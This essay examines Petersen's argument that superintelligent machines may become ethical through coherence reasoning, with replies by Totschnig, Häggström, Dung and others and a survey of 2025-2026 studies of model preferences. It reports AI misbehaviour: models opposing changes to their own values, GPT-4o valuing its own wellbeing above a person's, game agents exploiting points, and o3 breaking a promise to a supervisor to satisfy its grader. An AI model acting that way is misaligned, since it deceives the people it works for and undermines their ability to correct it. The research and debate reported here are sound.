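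Petersen's own example of learning a final goal, Scrooge, shows the difficulty. After Scrooge comes to value good cheer, his miserly past self is one of his predecessors, if anyone is. Yet nobody thinks he should therefore let the miser's wishes influence how he spends his money. Petersen could reply that coherence only requires Scrooge to consider those wishes along with everything else, and that other considerations outweigh them. But other considerations could outweigh the wishes of a machine's designers in the same way.

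The step is more convincing if the designers' intentions are evidence, since a machine trying to find out which goal it was supposed to have should certainly study the people who built it. But that machine would already have the final goal of doing what they meant, and someone would have had to give it that goal. In AI-VL, the value criterion would supply it.

Human beings offer a test of the backward step. Natural selection shaped people in ways that led them to reproduce, and many now know this. They do not conclude that they ought to have as many children as possible, and plenty use contraception. Petersen himself writes in *Machines learning values* that reproduction is the goal "nature imperfectly designed us to achieve", not our one true final goal.

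Evolution is not a direct counterexample, because it is not an agent. It has no intentions, so it cannot be a predecessor with goals to pass on, as human designers can.

Parents are a closer comparison, because they do have intentions. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm. She may understand what they wanted, and even be grateful, but still become a dentist. Petersen could say that she is not in her parents' teleological thread, because she does not share their goal. But if a machine is in its designers' thread only once it shares their goals, being in the thread cannot explain why it would come to share them.

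Petersen might say instead that the daughter already had desires of her own, whereas the machine's goal is still vague and has to get its details from somewhere. I think many readers will feel that this is his best answer only to the extent that the machine has no other starting desires that could supply those details.

### The mad scientist

Even a machine that adopted its designer's goals might not be ethical, because the designer might be evil. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who plans to take revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, by turning everything and everyone into paperclips. A machine that carried out her intentions would kill everyone.

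Petersen replies that the scientist is herself a successor of earlier threads. The machine would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's, so it would have no reason to consider only hers. While the machine is still working out its goal, and perhaps other agents are too, there may be no fact about who shares a thread with whom and, as Petersen puts it, "there are just a lot of goals".

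Many of these goals conflict, and the machine would handle the conflicts as it does those among its own goals, by looking for the most coherent arrangement. Petersen says that reasoning this way about all creatures' goals to form one's own "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He suggests that it resembles the impartial reasoning about one's own and others' goals that the utilitarian and Kantian traditions both require. A superintelligence would be exceptionally good at such reasoning, and so might become what he calls superethical.

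By this point the predecessors play almost no role in the argument. The machine was supposed to care about its designers' goals because they belonged to its own thread. If there are no definite threads, that is no longer a reason to care about the designers' goals in particular, and Petersen needs another reason for the machine to adopt anybody's goals.

Petersen compares the outcome with Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, where their wishes would agree. He also compares it with John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a method of testing moral principles against judgments about particular cases and revising either until they fit.

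The resemblance is real, but both methods start with more than coherence. Yudkowsky proposes that designers build his method into a machine, while Petersen's machine is supposed to arrive at it unprompted. Reflective equilibrium starts from moral judgments that somebody already holds, and a paperclip maximizer holds none. In the 2020 essay, Petersen proposes that designers give the machine basic reactions that match human judgments of right and wrong, such as an aversion to violence, so much of its ethics would come from them. Coherence reasoning would then find the principles that best unify these reactions, and the machine might conclude that violence is sometimes justified.

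### Whose goals count, and for how much

"All creatures" leaves open whose goals count and how to combine them. The forum post *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* raises the same difficulty for any plan to give every person a vote on ethics. Somebody has to decide who counts as a person and which voting system to use, and people may say they want different things depending on how they are asked. Petersen's machine would also have to decide whether to count animals, the dead, people not yet born and copies of itself. If a copy's goals count as much as a person's, a machine could outvote humanity by making enough copies.

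The weights matter just as much. In an invented example, 8 billion people want to stay alive, a machine has a rough goal of turning everything into paperclips, and it keeps whichever side has more total weight. If each person's goal has a weight of 1, the paperclip goal must weigh more than 8 billion to win, but if each has a weight of one-thousandth, it only needs to weigh more than 8 million.

Coherence alone does not determine how much weight each goal should get. Petersen could argue that a machine that sees no sharp lines between agents has no principled reason to discount anyone's goals. But it could still discount goals because they fit badly with what it already wants, as coherence reasoning normally does.

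Some conflicts may have no coherent resolution. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of someone who judges that she ought to choose soup over salad and also that she ought to choose salad over soup. Street resolves conflicts in favour of the judgment a person holds more deeply, but here both are equally shallow. The paper argues that, on Street's view, neither counts as a real judgment, so the person has no reason to choose either dish. A machine combining the goals of billions of people could face many evenly matched conflicts, most of them with more at stake.

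Gibbard's Caligula is relevant here too. He would need to know what his victims want to make them suffer as much as possible, but he reasons about their goals only as facts he can use. Petersen's argument requires the machine to consider adopting other creatures' goals as its own, and no amount of information about those goals forces it to do so.

Limiting the argument to complex goals that a machine has to learn doesn't help Petersen either. Suffering is about as hard to define as happiness, so a machine told to maximize suffering would also have to work out what it is. The machine could do so with great care, make all its beliefs and aims cohere, and still pursue suffering, like a better-informed Caligula. Petersen can rule this out only if the machine gives other people's goals some weight of their own from the start.

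### The 30% estimate

Petersen acknowledges that his argument depends on a number of claims that are each plausible but considerably less plausible together, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30%. He does not give a probability for each claim. He lists five that he finds in Bostrom, and the backward step to predecessors adds a sixth. If the six were independent and each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%.

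Other numbers give the same total, and the backward step looks weaker than the rest:

| Each of the five links from Bostrom | Backward step | All six |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 12% |

These figures are only illustrations. The links are probably not independent, since several depend on the same idea of coherence, and that could make the combined chance higher than the product of their probabilities. Superintelligences might also be ethical for reasons unrelated to Petersen's argument. But the argument also needs a seventh link, that respecting a wide array of goals amounts to being ethical, and putting that link at 82% would lower the total to about 25%. Petersen also sets aside machines with goals simple enough to program directly.

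Petersen says he would have given better odds before reading Bostrom's book, and that Bostrom would probably give worse ones. He thinks 30% is still high enough to change how people divide their money between AI safety and other causes, but he admits that it is "hardly a triumph" to conclude that the opposing view is only 70% probable. By 2020, when he called the chapter cold comfort, his hopes rested on designers deliberately building machines to learn humanlike values.

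## Replies and evidence, 2020–2026

Bostrom and Petersen could both be right, since the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and Petersen's argument is about what is likely. If 99 of every 100 superintelligences were ethical and the other one made paperclips, the thesis would still be true. Dung makes this point about a similar claim by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that a system learning to solve problems well would normally also learn to respond to ethical considerations. Railton's claim is, strictly speaking, compatible with the thesis, but it goes against its spirit, because people mostly use the thesis to argue that superintelligence is dangerous.

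### Goals simple enough to write down

Petersen's estimate covers machines that have to learn their goals, and he admits at the end of the chapter that some might not. Someone could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and leave the machine to work out how to make as many as possible. The machine would then have no reason to ask why anyone wanted paperclips. If such a simple goal could drive a superintelligence, Petersen says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

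He is inclined to think that it couldn't, though he puts "maybe" in front of each of his reasons:

- A goal may get some of its content from the means available for reaching it. A superintelligence has an enormous range of means, so its goal would be complex after all.
- A bare reward signal or a very simple utility function may not be enough to support a mind.
- Even a machine that had short-circuited its own reward might go through something like a scientific revolution, which would complicate what its goal was about.
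- There may be no sharp line between beliefs and desires. The machine would then be learning one very complex function from actions to their value, and it would be largely arbitrary how much of the complexity belonged to its goal.

The last reason is the most precise, but the standard formula for expected utility shows a problem with it:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)

Here P(w | a) is the probability that action a leads to world w, and U(w) is that world's score. Even if U only counts clips of a certain alloy, EU can be extremely complex. All that complexity is in P, because the machine has to know about mines, markets and armies to predict how many clips an action would produce. A philosopher could divide the function up differently on paper, but if an engineer had written U into the program, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal. AlphaZero already combines a simple final goal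 with very complicated play, although only in board games.

### Totschnig's reply

Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher at Universidad Diego Portales in Santiago, thinks Petersen does not need this exception. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he disputes the argument from goal-content integrity, which holds that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He objects that the argument treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes. He credits Petersen with showing, through the example of paperclips that nobody can use, that an agent's understanding of the world affects how it carries out a goal.

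Totschnig extends the point to exact specifications. Specifying the size of a paperclip requires a unit of length, and since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. That definition depends on what "light", "vacuum" and "second" mean, and those meanings depend on physical theories that could turn out to be wrong.

Suppose engineers had given a machine a goal involving phlogiston, a substance that chemists used to believe in. When the machine learned that phlogiston does not exist, it could stick to what the engineers meant, which would make the goal impossible, or try to work out what they would have meant if they had known better. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution. Even specifying where every particle in the universe should be would not help, since the machine might revise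 its ideas of particles, positions and times.

So every goal needs some interpretation. But Totschnig does not share Petersen's hope about where that interpretation will lead. Humans have held many different worldviews, and a superhuman machine's could be stranger than any of them. Nobody can predict how the machine would interpret its goal, so in effect it would be choosing its own.

Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only because it serves some value, and it would abandon a goal that served no value it recognised. Philosophers variously trace values to objective facts, reason, evolution or an agent's own will, and Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal on any of these views. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximizer, but also that we cannot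 hope to control a superintelligence.

The bad news is better supported than the good news. If nobody can predict the machine's goal, nobody can rule out one as deadly as making paperclips. A change of theory may also make little practical difference. Rulers stayed the same length when the metre was redefined in terms of the speed of light in 1983, and a machine that improved its theory of light might go on making almost exactly the clips its designers described. The argument about values assumes that a machine needs a further reason to pursue its final goal, which Bostrom would deny.

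Totschnig keeps Petersen's claim that goals need interpreting but does not use the teleological threads that Petersen relies on to make the interpretation friendly. If the step back to the designers' intentions fails, Petersen's argument leads to roughly Totschnig's conclusion that the machine settles its own goal and nobody knows what it will be.

### Can a machine reflect on its goal and keep it?

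Other philosophers have debated orthogonality without discussing Petersen's chapter. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, but orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals that someone has supplied.

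Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the usual account, it could realise that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can see beyond the board to the advantages of world domination, they see no reason it could not also reflect on its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would reject the second. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and that "killing everyone is bad in itself" is false for a program that measures everything by games won. He also relies on goal-content integrity, which means that a paperclip maximizer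 would normally keep its goal. It would switch to preserving ecosystems, however, if a more powerful machine offered it 10^17 paperclips to do so and threatened to destroy it if it refused.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it could, its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This is one half of Hume's dilemma, and Petersen's response applies here too. Häggström assumes that the machine has "clear insight" into its final goal, and he attributes people's changes of goal to their lack of such insight. Petersen thinks a machine with a complex goal would start out in much the same position as people. Häggström's answer works well for a machine with a definite goal but is less convincing for one still working out what its goal is.

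Häggström also describes a middle position, which he got from Stuart Armstrong. A machine might revise its final goal until it settles on one. If orthogonality is right, it could settle on almost any goal, while if every sufficiently intelligent machine discovers and obeys one true morality, it could settle on only one. The middle position is that it could settle on any of a limited number of goals, so designers would have to start it close to a good one. This fits Petersen's later view that a coherent machine's eventual goals depend partly on its initial ones.

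### Dung's test

Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if there are objective moral truths, intelligent agents can learn them, and knowing them compels agents to act on them. Dung argues that even these three conditions would not guarantee a moral superintelligence. Strong moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. (In a 2020 survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposing view.) But internalists can accept that a professor could write excellent ethics papers without caring about ethics, as long as the professor is not making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and still turn everyone into paperclips, and an internalist would conclude that it had not really judged killing to be wrong.

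Most of this objection does not apply to Petersen's argument, because his machine considers other creatures' goals while deciding what its own goal amounts to. If it settles on an ethical goal, it is already motivated to pursue it and does not need a separate desire to act on a moral belief. But Dung's distinction applies at an earlier stage, since the machine could, like Caligula, understand other creatures' goals and give them no weight.

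Dung also says that critics of orthogonality need to show that an agent must have particular final goals in order to have, or learn, certain abilities. Petersen instead argues in the opposite direction, that the ability to reason coherently leads to certain goals. This is a fair objection to Petersen only if he wants to refute the orthogonality thesis, and he needs only a claim about likelihood. To support that claim, he would have to show that machines able to learn complex goals usually end up with ethical ones.

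Dung thinks current practice supports orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, engineers can train a system to be good at maximizing almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether equally varied rewards could produce all the abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, a superintelligence's abilities would limit the goals it could have.

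Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects orthogonality for language models on different grounds. These models learn to predict human writing, so they pick up human values along with human knowledge. Heylighen says that a model designing a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. A machine that scored every option with a single utility function would have far too many options to search, since even a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions.

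Heylighen and Petersen are optimistic for nearly opposite reasons. Heylighen thinks conflicting values are useful because they keep one another in check, whereas Petersen expects a machine to become ethical by resolving the conflicts. Heylighen's argument applies best to systems that only predict text, but developers now also train language models with rewards, which could change what the models pursue.

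### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce its influence. They then looked for scores that would explain each model's choices, using this formula:

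P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much the score varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better a single set of scores predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The scores fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, the chance of a circular preference was below 1%. An example is preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. When these models could answer freely, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

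The models' preferences were not always admirable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their own values changed. This opposition to value change looks like goal-content integrity, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that models actively resist it.

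These results suggest that preferences can become more consistent without becoming fair, as one would expect from Gibbard's coherent Caligula. They do not directly test Petersen's claim, because he means much more by coherence than a consistent ranking. His machine would also have to fit its goals to its beliefs and consider the goals of other agents.

Several researchers doubt that the models' preferences are as coherent as they look. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a model with no preference between two countries still has to name one, so a weak association with a country's name might decide the answer. They cite an experiment by Ariba Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given a neutral option, chose it every time.

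In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) had a language model write six variations of each of 146 statements, three worse in some respect and three better. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, but according to Graham and colleagues, models at every level of capability often did not. Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning seemed to matter more for coherence than model size did. That is mildly encouraging for Petersen, who expects machines to become coherent by reasoning.

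A model's choices on a questionnaire may also be poor predictors of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to seven models' preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, however, the stated preferences did not predict how the models behaved on real tasks.

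### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models err consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or at random. They gave models the same science questions, coding tasks and safety questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. They measured incoherence as variance's share of total error.

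More of the models' error was random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. If this continued up to superintelligence, it would count against both Bostrom and Petersen, since a machine that fails at random is neither a relentless paperclip maximizer nor an ideal ethical reasoner.

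But the measure is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has 6 units of consistent error and 4 of random error, while a larger one has 1 and 3. The larger model has less of both, but its incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small model. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend.

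In their own experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that were hard to misread and hard to be indifferent about, such as whether it is all right to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and used another model to sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Answers from the 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A model that the researchers had further trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and its descriptions of itself were incompatible across answers.

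The standard models' consistency may reflect training on similar questions, so a good score does not prove that they have coherent goals. The insecure-code model shows that new training can leave a system with conflicting tendencies, which Petersen's machine would try to reconcile. But the model gave each answer separately and was never shown the contradictions, so this did not test whether it could resolve them.

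### The grader or the developers

Petersen expects a machine to give weight to what its makers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a conflict between developers' intentions and the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The two normally agree, so a model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers intend.

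To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the prompt had simply stated these preferences, the model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

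| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

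In Petersen's terms, the developers are the model's predecessors. The late version had learned what they wanted but still tended to follow the grader instead, sometimes after acknowledging in its reasoning that the two conflicted. This is evidence against expecting a machine to adopt its makers' goals just because it knows them. Petersen could reply that the makers also chose the grader, so the model was following one sign of their intentions over another, and that a superintelligence would be better at telling which sign to trust. But it would also be better at working out what its grader rewards. The experiment also does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.
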